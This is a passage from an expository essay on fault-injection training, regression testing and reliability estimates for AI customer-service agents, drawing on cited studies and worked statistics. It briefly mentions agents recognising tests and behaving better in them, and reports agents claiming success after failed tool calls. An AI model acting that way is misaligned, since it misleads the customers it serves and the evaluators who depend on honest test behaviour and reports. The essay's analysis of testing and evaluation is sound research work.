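The Netflix tool chose new experiments according to the results of earlier ones. Trainers can likewise use the agent's results to choose which faults it practises next. In adversarial training, they look for the cases on which the model does worst. In a curriculum, such as Chen and colleagues' five phases, they start with easier cases and add harder ones as the agent improves.

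Other methods study the agent's mistakes in more detail. *SENTINEL* generates tasks from failed attempts. *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026) also adapts training to specific kinds of failure instead of simply making it harder. It uses a language model to redesign the training environment, and it was tested in a grid world where several agents must navigate without getting in one another's way.

An agent's weaknesses change as it learns. *SEAL* (2026) describes how feedback from a fixed training environment may not address the agent's new failures, and so may teach it little. It proposes adjusting the agent and the environment together, including the feedback on failed actions, while leaving the tasks, tools and rewards unchanged.

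In the search at Netflix, each experiment added to a model of the system that stayed useful until someone changed the software, but a trainer's list of weak spots can go out of date after any update to the weights. The scores from an adaptive search also give a poor estimate of the coverage factor, because the search deliberately picks faults that the agent handles badly.

### When the hardest fault teaches nothing

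An injector that always chose the fault that gave the agent the lowest score would soon settle on faults that no agent could recover from. If every route to the order is down and only a completed refund earns a reward, every attempt scores zero and the agent learns nothing. Adversarial training on images avoids this problem because an altered photograph of a cat still has a correct label.

Regret, the gap between the best achievable score on a task and the agent's score, is a better guide. The best achievable score is usually unknown, so *SPADE* (2026), a method for generating training environments such as games, estimates it with hints. The same language model plays a game with and without a short written hint, and the game designer's reward is the average score with the hint minus the average score without it. This implements an objective from PAIRED, a 2020 method that used a second agent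 to estimate the best achievable score.

Applied to the support desk, the calculation might look like this, again with made-up scores:

| Fault | Score without hint | Score with hint | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up works on the second call | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Look-up is down, account search works | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| No route to the order | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent has mastered the short failure and can't do anything about the last fault, which has no route, so it has most to gain from practising the switch to the account search. The last fault is useless here only because the reward ignores escalation. If the reward for escalating were 0.5, and a hint to pass such cases to a human raised the agent's score from 0.05 to 0.45, the regret would be 0.40 and the fault would be worth practising. The trainer would still have to stop the agent from escalating cases it could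 solve.

The estimate depends on how good the hint is. In *SPADE*, the same language model designs a game and writes its hint, so a solvable task will look impossible if the model fails to produce a useful hint.

*Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues, 2019) addresses the same problem in simulated robots that had to hop or run. Too narrow a range of simulated conditions produced robots that couldn't cope with others, and too wide a range could make them worse overall. The method therefore gave robots less practice in conditions where rewards stayed low, with a penalty for moving too far from the original range. For the hopping robot, torso sizes initially ranged from −0.1 to 0.2, which included impossible negative sizes. Training narrowed the range to about 0.0015 to 0.09, and seven repetitions gave similar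 limits. The conditions the method kept for this robot closely matched those in which a robot trained from scratch could learn the task.

Difficult data can hold back learning even when every task has a solution. In a separate experiment without injected faults, Wu and colleagues trained models on 1,000 travel requests of different difficulty. Models trained only on hard requests succeeded 25.9% of the time, compared with 45.3% for those trained only on easy requests and 49.9% for those trained on a mixture. Successful attempts at the hard requests were so rare that the model trained on them failed to learn even the basic rules of planning a trip.

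An adaptive injector can't tell from low reward alone whether a task is impossible or the agent hasn't learned it yet, so it may give up on a fault too early. Mozifian and colleagues saw a version of this in some experiments. When they judged the robot only on conditions from the changing training mix, the mix collapsed, because conditions dropped from it no longer came up. They prevented this by judging the robot on conditions from the original range.

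The same thing can happen with easy faults. Once the agent has mastered short timeouts, its regret on them is close to zero, and an injector that chooses faults by regret will rarely produce them. Later updates can then change how the agent responds to a timeout without affecting its reward.

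## Can a repaired failure be kept repaired?

After fixing the refund program, the engineer at the support desk keeps the test that exposed the bug. Engineers call it a regression test because it guards against a regression, the loss of something that used to work. Whenever anyone changes the program, the test injects the look-up timeout again and checks that the program retries twice and then passes the case to a human. Each repaired bug adds a test, and many teams run all of them before every release.

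This works because the repair is confined to a few lines in one handler, so editing the page that displays past orders doesn't affect it. The program also responds to the same timeout the same way each time, so the test only has to pass once. The result holds until someone edits the handler or its surroundings change, for instance if the order service starts reporting failures under a new error code.

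### Repairs that share their weights

Repairing one of an agent's failures can change its other responses, because they all come from the same weights. Suppose a shop's agent has learned to retry after a timeout, and the shop then trains it to escalate when the order system is down for the day. The new training makes escalating more likely after a server error, but it may also make escalating more likely after a timeout, so that the agent hands over cases that a retry would have solved.

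Sculley and colleagues at Google had already described this problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) as "changing anything changes everything". They were writing about models that combine many input signals, where changing one signal can alter the weight the model gives to all the others.

The extreme case is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an earlier skill while it trains on a new one. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a very small language model on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed as it learned each new one.

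Forgetting can also end an agent's training. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) describes a method in which the model being trained must also follow written instructions for judging and improving its own actions. The model got no practice at following those instructions during training and gradually got worse at it. In every run, the score eventually fell to zero.

Averages logged during training may not reveal the early stages of such a decline. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) compares the probabilities that an agent in training gives to its words with those of a reference model. The largest gaps grew steadily in the steps after tool calls, while the overall loss and reward looked stable. The experiments were small and measured changes in probability rather than failed recoveries. But the steps after tool calls are where an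 agent responds to faults, so a trainer has reason to track them separately.

### Negative flips

A new version can score higher overall and still fail cases that the old one passed. Researchers call these cases negative flips. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted them in five updates between successive open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They had each model always choose its most likely next word, so that random sampling could not cause a flip. Some of their results:

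| Update | Test | Change in score | Solved by old version | Of these, failed by new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | School mathematics | +3.1 points | 1,196 | 31 (2.6%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Short programs | +2.8 points | 296 | 40 (13.5%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Multiple choice | −0.6 points | 951 | 277 (29.1%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | Harder mathematics | +1.8 points | 449 | 248 (55.2%) |

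The two Qwen rows come from the same update and show nearly the same gain, but the share of lost cases is five times as high for programs. Some of the lost cases on the multiple-choice test were probably lucky guesses by the old model rather than lost skills. These updates also replaced one released model with another, a much larger change than a few rounds of fault training. But the shop can still miss lost cases on a smaller scale if it sees its agent's recovery rate rise from 80% to 85% and doesn't check whether the agent still handles the cases it handled before.

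Retesting only the cases where the old version was unsure would save work, but it would miss many flips. Sheng and Lu paired cases that had flipped with cases that had survived, and measured how often the old model had been less confident about the flipped one. This happened in 74% to 84% of pairs on the larger multiple-choice test, depending on the update, and in 44% to 70% on the programming tests, where 50% is chance.

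### Testing with a failure and training on it

If a look-up times out and the agent refunds $90 for headphones that cost $60, the shop can keep this failure as a test, much as the engineer did, or train the agent on it.

Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, built a workbench for the first use. It runs an agent up to three times on the same task:

1. In the clean run, the agent uses its real tools and the workbench records every reply.
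2. In the faulted run, the workbench plays the recorded replies back but changes exactly one, for example to a timeout. If the agent then makes calls that it didn't make before, those go to the real tools.
3. In the mitigated run, the developer wraps the agent in some extra code, such as a program that repeats failed calls, and the workbench injects the identical fault at the same call.

If every check that failed in the second run passes in the third, the workbench marks the fix as confirmed. In one example, an agent built on a Llama model had to find out whether an automated job's schedule was valid. The checking tool timed out, and the agent reported success anyway. With the retry wrapper, the same timeout led to a second call, which returned the real answer, and the agent reported it correctly.

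The workbench comes with 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 fault types. Retrying raised the weakest agent's pass rate on timeouts, which had been as low as 30%, to 100%. Mazumder and Lia point out that a confirmed fix covers one fault in one scenario and doesn't certify the agent in general. Every fix they tested was ordinary code around an unchanged model, so their experiment doesn't show whether a fix learned by the model itself would last.

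*SENTINEL* uses an agent's failures to generate new training tasks. The agent, a 4-billion-parameter model, practises retail customer service with tools that work normally, so the failures are its own mistakes, such as exchanging the wrong version of a product. After every 12 batches of attempts, another language model reads a sample of failed and successful runs and describes the recurring errors. A task generator then carries out a valid sequence of tool calls in the training database and writes a customer request that requires those calls, worded to provoke one of the errors. If the agent keeps confusing similar products, for example, the new request might involve two that differ only in colour. Each round adds at most ten new tasks to the training set, which keeps the original ones.

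On the retail benchmark, training on failures raised the agent's success rate on a single attempt from 66.4% to 74.9%. Reinforcement learning on general tasks, written without reference to those failures, raised it only to 69.0%. A stronger version of the model, which had already learned from example transcripts, started at 74.3%. General training lowered its score to 68.1%, while training on failures raised it to 78.1%. The results come from one small model in one domain, and they are averages, so they don't show how many of the original failures stayed repaired.

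The same failure can't work well for both training and testing. If the shop trains on the headphones case and then replays it, a pass may mean that the agent has learned to retry failed look-ups, or only that it has learned to refund $60 for headphones. If the shop keeps the case only for testing, the result is informative but the agent gets no practice from it. *SENTINEL* avoids the problem by using different customers, orders and products in training and in the benchmark, although the tools and rules are the same.

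The boundary is less clear in *TRACE*, where Kang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) also generated new training tasks from an agent's failures. They used the agent's failures on a customer-service benchmark to choose which skills the tasks would teach, then measured improvement on the same benchmark. The score is better evidence about that benchmark than about customer service elsewhere.

The shop could apply *SENTINEL*'s approach on a small scale by training on variants of the headphones case, with other products, prices and error messages, and keeping the original for testing. Even a test kept out of training loses some value if the shop uses it every time it chooses between versions.

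### How many runs a regression test needs

A single test run can show whether a deterministic program has regressed. That doesn't work for an agent that handles a timeout correctly 95% of the time, because it will sometimes fail without having regressed, and if it slips to 90% it will still pass most runs.

The repeated trials in *SENTINEL* show that one pass is weak evidence of a repair. The best agent trained from the original model succeeded on 74.9% of single attempts, but on only 51.2% of runs of three attempts at the same task did it succeed every time. So after one success, the chance that the next two attempts also succeed is 51.2/74.9, or about 68%. If a team considered a failure repaired after one pass, about a third of these repairs would fail again within two more attempts.

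To detect a fall from 95% to 90%, the shop needs to choose two error rates. A common choice is a 5% two-sided test, which wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time when the versions are equal, with 80% power, which means that it detects a real fall of this size 80% of the time. With p₁ and p₂ as the two success rates and p̄ as their average, the number of runs for each version is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

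For 0.95 and 0.90, the numerator is (0.730 + 0.312)², or about 1.086. Dividing by 0.05² = 0.0025 gives just over 434, so the shop needs 435 runs of each version. Checking 50 old faults takes 21,750 runs of every new version. Even if nothing had changed, about one of the 50 comparisons would wrongly show a fall.

Larger falls take far fewer runs to detect. A fall from 95% to 50% would show up in about 15 runs per version. Small differences also take many runs to detect on whole benchmarks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that each agent needs about 9 complete runs of a benchmark to establish a 2-point improvement and 36 to establish a 1-point improvement.

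Too few runs can't show whether an agent has become worse, so *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for regression testing agents, allows three verdicts. A version fails if the fall in its success rate is statistically significant and large enough to matter. It passes if there is no significant fall and the test had enough runs to detect one. Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive, as it would be for the shop if it ran each version ten times and saw nine or ten successes from both.

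One way to reduce the number of runs is to replay from a fixed point. The shop saves the conversation up to the moment before the fault and starts every run there. Each run is then shorter, always reaches the fault, and no longer fails because of something earlier. If unrelated mistakes account for about 4 percentage points of failure in both versions, removing them changes the success rates being compared from 95% and 90% to roughly 99% and 94%, a comparison that needs 211 runs per version.

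Another way to reduce the number of runs is to test the two versions in pairs, with the same customer, order and fault, and count only the pairs in which one version succeeds and the other fails. This helps if certain cases are hard for both versions. If the new version fails every case that the old one fails, plus another 5%, the shop needs 155 pairs. If the two versions' failures are unrelated, pairing doesn't reduce the number of runs needed.

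The old version is a frozen checkpoint, so its results stay valid. Once the shop knows that version's success rate almost exactly, it needs to run only the new version.

| Design | Runs needed to detect a fall from 95% to 90% |
|---|---|
| Independent runs of both versions | 435 of each |
| Replay from just before the fault, removing 4 points of unrelated failures | 211 of each |
| Paired runs, with complete overlap in the old version's failures | 155 of each |
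| Old version's rate already known almost exactly | 185 of the new version |

A tester can also remove the randomness by having the model always choose its most likely next word. Mazumder and Lia ran their agents this way with recorded tool replies, and a second run of 36 scenarios gave identical results. But a repeatable test follows only one of the paths the agent might take with real customers, so the shop would still need many differently worded cases.

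### Rehearsing old faults

Conventional repairs cause regressions too. If the engineer copies her retry code from the look-up to the refund call, the program may refund a customer twice, and her regression test for the look-up will still pass. Automatic repair programs can also produce patches that pass the tests without fixing the bug.

A learner has the advantage that it can practise its old faults again. In this method, called rehearsal or replay, the trainer mixes examples of earlier tasks into the training for a new one. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) traces the idea to work by Robins in 1995. One practical example is the recipe in the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), which mixes some of a model's original training data, and examples that the model generated itself, into its further training. Rehearsal is especially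 easy for injected faults because the injector can reproduce an old fault on demand.

Rehearsal can greatly reduce forgetting. When Marek and colleagues repeated their four-task experiment, they froze a copy of the model before each new task and had it generate examples of the earlier ones. Training on these alongside the new task eliminated the forgetting. They then taught a small Llama model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Ordinary training lowered its scores on general-knowledge questions. This drop almost disappeared when they had the model generate its own practice text and penalised it for changing its predictions on that text.

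Results were more modest in *In-Cell Learning* (2026), which reports training a language model on six bodies of text in turn and testing it on facts from all of them. The model averaged 12.6% without rehearsal and 31.0% with it. The higher score was still only about half of what training on all the text at once achieved. Rehearsal also made the model somewhat worse at learning the newest text, and *In-Cell Learning* doesn't establish that the gain would still outweigh this loss over a longer sequence, such as the one a shop with 50 old faults would have.

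Rehearsal also needs spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained one small model on so much text that it had little capacity left, and it could then get better at Spanish only by getting worse at English. Developers often train small models for a long time because such models are cheap to run, so a customer-service agent could well have this problem.

These experiments rehearsed arithmetic, facts and text rather than recovery from tool faults, and they didn't use reinforcement learning. With the group-based advantage described earlier, rehearsing an old fault does nothing to protect the skill while all eight attempts succeed. The training program in *SENTINEL* drops such groups.

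This form of rehearsal repairs a skill after it has begun to fade, because the agent learns nothing from a group with no failures. If the success rate has fallen to 95%, only about a third of the groups will contain a failure. Suppose the shop sets aside a fifth of 10,000 training episodes for its 50 old faults. Each fault then gets 40 episodes, or five groups, and on average the agent will learn from fewer than two of them. A penalty for drifting from the earlier model applies all the time. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* reports that such a penalty prevented collapse and allowed longer training, but did not improve the final score much.

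Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. *RL's Razor* (2025) compares the two on the same prompts across several language-model tasks, including tool use, using dozens of models trained with different settings. As the supervised models approached high accuracy on a new task, their scores on unrelated benchmarks fell quickly. Reinforcement learning lowered those scores less for the same gain on the new task. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports a similar result for robots that learned tasks one after another. They forgot little under reinforcement learning but a great deal when the researchers used supervised fine-tuning instead. This is encouraging for fault training, but reinforcement learning alone doesn't guarantee that an agent will retain what it learned, because the agent whose score fell to zero was also trained this way.

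### Keeping the repair out of the shared weights

The shop could also try to keep an agent's repairs local, as they are in code, by keeping the old version and sending it the cases that the new one is likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this with the riskiest 10% of cases. In the three examples they examined closely, a signal based on comparing the two versions caught between 27% and 31% of the negative flips. But the old model also failed some cases that the new one would have solved. Overall accuracy fell by 0.3 points in one example, stayed level in another and rose by 1.8 points in the third, which was tested on only 164 programs.

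Another option is to store each repair in its own set of weights. Kang and colleagues left their original model unchanged and trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, for each of four skills it lacked. The original model chose which adapter to use at the start of each task. With separate adapters, the model passed 47.0% of 164 customer-service tasks, compared with 40.9% for a single adapter trained on all four skills and 32.9% for the original model. Separate adapters passed only about ten more tasks than the single adapter, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

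With this arrangement, retraining one adapter can't damage another. For faults, though, the agent chooses its adapter too early. When the customer first asks for a refund, nothing indicates whether the order look-up will time out, so the agent would have to choose again after the fault occurred.

Mazumder and Lia tested the most local kind of repair, code around the agent that catches a failure before the agent sees it. An engineer can check a retry wrapper with an ordinary regression test, and retraining the agent doesn't alter it. This works when there is an error to catch, but when a tool returned an out-of-date value with no error message, the weakest agent in their study passed only three or four of ten scenarios, whichever wrapper they used. The agent itself has to notice that the value is old, so that repair has to go into the weights, where a later update can undo it.

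## How much confidence does a passed fault test give?

Suppose the shop's agent has passed all its fault tests, old and new, and the shop has to decide whether to trust it with refunds. In 1972 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on the remark, explains that Dijkstra allowed exceptions. If a function has a finite set of inputs, for instance, someone can try them all, but the shop can't test its agent on everything customers might type.

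*Principles of Chaos Engineering* is more optimistic, holding that the harder it is to disrupt a system's steady state, the more confidence engineers can have in the system. The two views are compatible because enough passes make frequent failure unlikely without proving that the system can't fail.

### The rule of three

Suppose the conventional refund program mishandles a fraction p of timeouts, and an engineer injects n timeouts independently of one another. The probability that the program passes every test is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that n passes leave plausible, she sets this probability to 5%:

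(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

By the rule of three, if a program passes all n tests, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that it fails at most about 3/n of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons whose patients have not yet had a particular complication, and give it for n above 30. With 300 passes and no failures, the limit is 1%. Lowering it to 0.01% would take 30,000 passes.

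The 95% describes the testing method. If the true failure rate were 1%, 300 passes in a row would happen only about 5% of the time. The probability that this program fails less than 1% of the time isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before testing.

The rule holds only if the tests resemble real use, the system stays the same, and nobody chose the system because it passed these tests.

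Tests must resemble real use in more than the type of fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that the same program can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that testers cannot use a result from one environment to predict reliability in another. Tests also fail to resemble real use if an agent recognises them and behaves better in them, even when the injected faults are realistic. The tests also have to be independent. If the engineer runs the headphones case 300 times, she learns little about other orders.

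If the program fails test 201 and a programmer fixes it, the first 200 passes were by a different program. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that a bad fix can make the program worse by any amount. They see only one way to gain confidence in a fix, which is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. If the repaired program passes 100 tests, the rule gives a limit of 3%.

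### The limits with fixed software

Even when all these conditions hold, testing can't establish very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Software that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so the average wait for a failure would be more than a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

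They also considered whether testers could extrapolate from a program's improvement as programmers remove its bugs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six successive versions. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini found a similar law of diminishing returns in data from a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing finds the bugs that cause frequent failures early, and the remaining bugs contribute less to the failure rate.

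They also calculated that, for an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability of another t hours without a failure after t₀ failure-free hours is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. If we count refunds instead of hours, 300 clean refunds give about an even chance that the next 300 will also be clean, and about a 10% chance for the next 2,700. An observer can be confident of far better odds only if most of that confidence comes from before the test.

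For conventional code, some confidence can come from reading the error handler. An agent has no handler to read, so the tests have to supply more of the evidence. The training method's past success adds little if the method has been used only a few times. Littlewood and Strigini show that, with no prior knowledge of a method, the expected chance that it will succeed again after n successes in n attempts is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A training method that has produced one reliable agent in one attempt would therefore have an expected two-in-three chance of producing another.

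The shop may be content with a 1% limit, and 300 simulated refunds are easy to run. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. They argue that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test set-up and the program that judges the results can be trusted. For example, if the shop's grader misses half of all wrong refunds, 300 apparent passes support a limit of 2% rather than 1%.

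### What training does to the rule

The rule of three works because a bad system is unlikely to pass. If an agent mishandles 20% of real timeouts, its probability of passing 300 independent tests drawn from real use is 0.8^300, which is practically zero.

Now suppose the agent was trained on the 300 tests until it passed them all. It would be about equally likely to pass them whether it mishandles 20% of real timeouts or 0.1%, so the shop can't use the result to tell which is true. Training on the tests breaks the condition that nobody should choose a system for passing them.

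The agent also changes between training rounds, so the passes belong to many different agents. Butler and Finelli assume that the probability of failure per input is constant, and add that testing would be even harder if it changed, because testers would have to estimate it separately for each point in time. Freezing the checkpoint removes that problem but doesn't undo the selection, because the frozen weights are the ones that passed.

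The shop could have the injector generate 300 new cases with other customers, products and prices. Memorised answers wouldn't help with these, so passing them all would put an upper bound on the agent's failure rate for the kinds of faults the injector produces. It wouldn't bound the failure rate on real faults unless the injected faults match them, as the earlier example of the agent that retried without limit showed.

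The same applies to the chaos engineers' claim. If a system was never trained on the injected faults, a steady state that resists many kinds of them is good evidence that the system is robust. But training an agent on those faults makes its steady state hard to disrupt with them, even if other faults still disrupt it easily.

### The best of twenty checkpoints

Choosing a checkpoint by its test results can also weaken a test that the agent never trained on. Suppose the shop holds back 100 fault episodes that resemble real use, tries 20 checkpoints saved during training on all of them, and releases the one with the fewest failures. Suppose also that every checkpoint truly fails 5% of the time and that their results are independent.

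Each checkpoint fails five episodes on average, but chance makes some look better. The probability that one checkpoint passes all 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The probability that at least one of the 20 does so is 1 − 0.994^20, or about 11%. The full results for the best checkpoint are:

| Failures shown by the best checkpoint | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 1 | 42% |
| 2 | 39% |
| 3 or more | 8% |

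The average is about 1.4 failures, so the shop would report a failure rate of about 1.4% for an agent that fails 5% of the time, even though no held-out episode affected the weights. If it tested the same checkpoint on 100 new episodes, it should expect five failures.

The example overstates the bias from choosing the best score, because checkpoints from the same training run have similar weights and are likely to fail many of the same episodes. If all 20 failed exactly the same episodes, choosing the best would not bias the score at all. Choosing the highest scorer is still a reasonable way to find a good checkpoint if some really are better, but the shop shouldn't report the winning score as the agent's failure rate.

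A simple correction allows for the number of candidates. If each of 20 checkpoints fails at rate p, the probability that at least one passes all n episodes is at most 20(1 − p)^n. Setting this bound to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about ln(400)/n, or 6/n. A perfect score by the best of 20 on 100 episodes supports a limit of about 6%, compared with 3% for a checkpoint the shop chose beforehand. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) note in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that correcting for multiple tests is easy when the list of candidates is known and doesn't depend on the held-out data.

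### Feedback from the held-out faults

Teams rarely work from a fixed list. At the shop, someone might see that the seventh checkpoint did badly on the held-out episodes, raise the penalty for repeated calls and train again. That decision makes the next agent depend on those episodes. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, describes how this happens in machine-learning competitions, where teams keep adjusting their models after seeing their scores on the same hidden data. Their public leaderboard scores keep rising while the models' true performance doesn't. He sees the same danger when a company repeatedly uses one benchmark to check improvements before releasing them.

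Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated the effect on artificial data in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*. They generated 10,000 random variables for each data point and assigned one of two labels at random, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data. A simulated analyst chose variables that seemed to predict the label in both the training data and the held-out data, then combined up to 500 of them into a classifier. Its measured accuracy was over 63% on both sets, which had 10,000 points each.

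The more the feedback reveals, the more it can raise the chance of a misleading result. Dwork and colleagues bound this effect by counting the possible messages. If all the feedback fits into k bits, there are at most 2^k possible sequences of feedback, and so at most 2^k possible final agents. The chance of a misleading result is therefore at most 2^k times what it would be for one agent fixed in advance.

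Suppose the shop gets only a pass or a fail after each of 20 rounds, then tests the final agent on the same held-out episodes. There are 2^20 possible sequences of results, about a million, so the upper limit on the failure rate after a clean final test rises from 3/n to about 17/n. To support a limit of 1%, the shop would need about 1,700 episodes instead of 300. If it saw the exact number of failures out of 100 each time, it would need about 9,500. These are worst-case figures, and the actual effect of reusing the episodes may be much smaller, but they give the shop a reason to limit the feedback it gets from each round.

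Their reusable holdout applies this idea more cleverly. An algorithm called Thresholdout holds the held-out data and answers the analyst's questions in three steps:

1. It compares the score on the training data with the score on the held-out data.
2. If the two are close, it returns only the training score, so the analyst learns nothing more than that the scores agree.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

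The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. The noise prevents the analyst from learning enough about individual held-out examples to fit them. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting and gave a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy.

The remedy is only partial. According to Hardt, the number of times the data can be reused grows roughly as the square of the number of held-out examples. *The Generic Holdout*, a later paper, compares this with the exponentially many questions a data set can support when no question depends on the answer to another.

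The method is also a poor fit for a small set of fault tests. Even with 10,000 held-out examples, Dwork and colleagues set the threshold at 4 percentage points in their experiment, so the shop might not learn whether its agent fails 1% or 5% of the time. Thresholdout uses up its budget when training and held-out scores differ. A shop that holds back new types of fault expects them to differ, so nearly every question could use up some of the budget. The guarantee covers only faults like those in the held-out set.

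### Can evidence count twice?

Philosophers of science have long debated a similar question about theories. John Worrall argues that evidence a scientist used to build a theory doesn't support it the way other evidence can. If she adjusts a number in her theory until it matches a measurement, she is guaranteed a match even if the theory is false. Philosophers often call evidence that played no part in building the theory "use-novel."

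According to Worrall, a measurement used to fix a number in a theory can still show which version of the theory is right, if the general theory already has independent support. The measurement can't support the general theory as well.

In Deborah Mayo's account, a claim has passed a severe test only if the test would very probably have given a worse result had the claim been false. Using the same data to build a claim and to test it often makes the test less severe, but not always. One of her examples is a class's average exam score, calculated by adding up the students' marks and dividing by the number of students. The claim about the average is built entirely from the data, yet the same data support it about as strongly as any evidence could, because the calculation would have given a different answer if the average were different.

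The counter-view is therefore right that used data can support a claim, but it matters which claim. Suppose an agent trained on the headphones case, and its frozen checkpoint then passes that case 300 times, with its choices sampled afresh each time. This is good evidence that the checkpoint handles that case at least 99% of the time, because if it failed more often, the shop would probably have seen a failure. That reasoning holds whether or not the agent trained on the case.

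The same passes are hardly any evidence that the agent recovers from failed look-ups in general, since it may only have learned the right refund for headphones. A timed-out look-up for a kettle is a more severe test, because an agent that had learned only the headphone refund would almost certainly fail it.

Worrall's point about fixing a number has a counterpart here too. If separate experiments had established that agents which learn to handle timeouts under a certain training recipe usually handle overloaded services too, a pass on the training faults would show that the recipe had worked this time. Those separate experiments would then support the inference that the agent can probably handle overloaded services. But the experiments on unseen faults described earlier are too few, and their results too mixed, for the shop to rely on them in this way.

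An agent's failure on a fault it has practised is much more informative than its success. If it still mishandles a timeout after thousands of attempts, its developers have good reason to doubt that it recovers well from similar faults.

### When the same result is different evidence

Two runs of the same fault test can also provide different evidence. *SSCBench* examined this with faults that gave agents false information. Suppose the refund tool reports success but no money moves, and the agent tells the customer that her refund is on its way. The agent may have read an account record that showed no refund and ignored it, or it may never have checked. A grader that records only the false statement can't distinguish these cases.

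The study used the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. It injected four kinds of fault, with 30 cases of each: a moved return date, a changed payment category, a substituted product option, and a blocked change to a flight booking that the tool still reported as successful. The researchers accepted a case only if the agent could have used its normal tools to find evidence against the false information before relying on it. Five model configurations produced 1,191 runs with faults, each on a task that the same configuration had solved without a fault.

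For every run, the researchers recorded when the contradicting evidence appeared and when the agent first used the false information. The main analysis of the blocked bookings covers 141 runs:

| When the agent saw that the booking had not changed | Runs | Runs that relied on the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Before first using the report | 57 | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

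The agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs, or 72%, but in 84 runs they had not seen any contrary evidence when they acted. In the 57 runs where they had, they still relied on the report in 17, or 30%.

Results for individual models can be even easier to misread. DeepSeek V4 Pro relied on the false report in all 30 of its runs, and none of those runs showed it the unchanged booking. This is strong evidence that it doesn't check, but it doesn't tell us what the model would do if it checked. In the rule of three, n counts only the runs that tested the claim. No run tested what the model does after checking, so n is zero and the rule gives no limit.

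Whether the agents checked also depended on the interface. When the researchers removed a cue to read the booking again, the number of runs in which agents reread it fell from 61 to 18 out of 115, and the number in which they relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115. A shop that tested its agent with the cue in place could therefore find that the agent fails many of the tests it had passed after a small change to a tool. Repeating a test didn't always recreate the same conditions either. In 11 of 89 combinations of case and model, the order of evidence and use changed between repeated runs.

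A correct final answer can hide such differences too. In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence came late, the agent had stopped endorsing the false report by the end. That helps a customer who is still in the conversation, but it doesn't undo what the agent did in the meantime. In 14 of the 17 runs where the agent had the evidence in time and relied on the report anyway, it still endorsed the report at the end.

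The researchers also tested whether automated graders could find the runs in which agents had relied on false information, using 120 runs labelled by human reviewers. One diagnostic tool, given a description of the fault, found 93% of these failures when contrary evidence appeared before the agent used the false information, and 90% when it appeared afterwards. It found only 9% when the run contained no contrary evidence. If a grader found only 9% of failures in the shop's tests, 300 apparent passes would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 11%.

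## Does tested software also adapt to its tests?

The refund program stays the same while an engineer tests it, but she repairs it afterwards, so next month's version depends partly on which faults she injected. Over a year, the program and the people who maintain it behave much like a learner. Let s_q be the version that a team releases after a year of drills with the fault mix q. Its score on any fault depends on q, as a trained agent's does. On this view, the contrast between fixed systems and learners holds only during a test.

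Chaos engineers would mostly agree that tested software adapts to its tests, because they run drills partly to change what their colleagues build. The important question is whether engineers who practise on injected faults learn to handle failure in general or only the faults in the drill.

### Chaos Monkey's effect on engineers

Netflix's Chaos Monkey shuts down randomly chosen servers that run the live service. Netflix (2011) compared this to puncturing a tyre in the driveway every Sunday afternoon to check that the spare is inflated and that you remember how to fit it. Chaos Monkey runs on working days, with engineers standing by to deal with whatever breaks. The engineers then build automatic recovery, so that nobody notices when a server fails at three on a Sunday morning.

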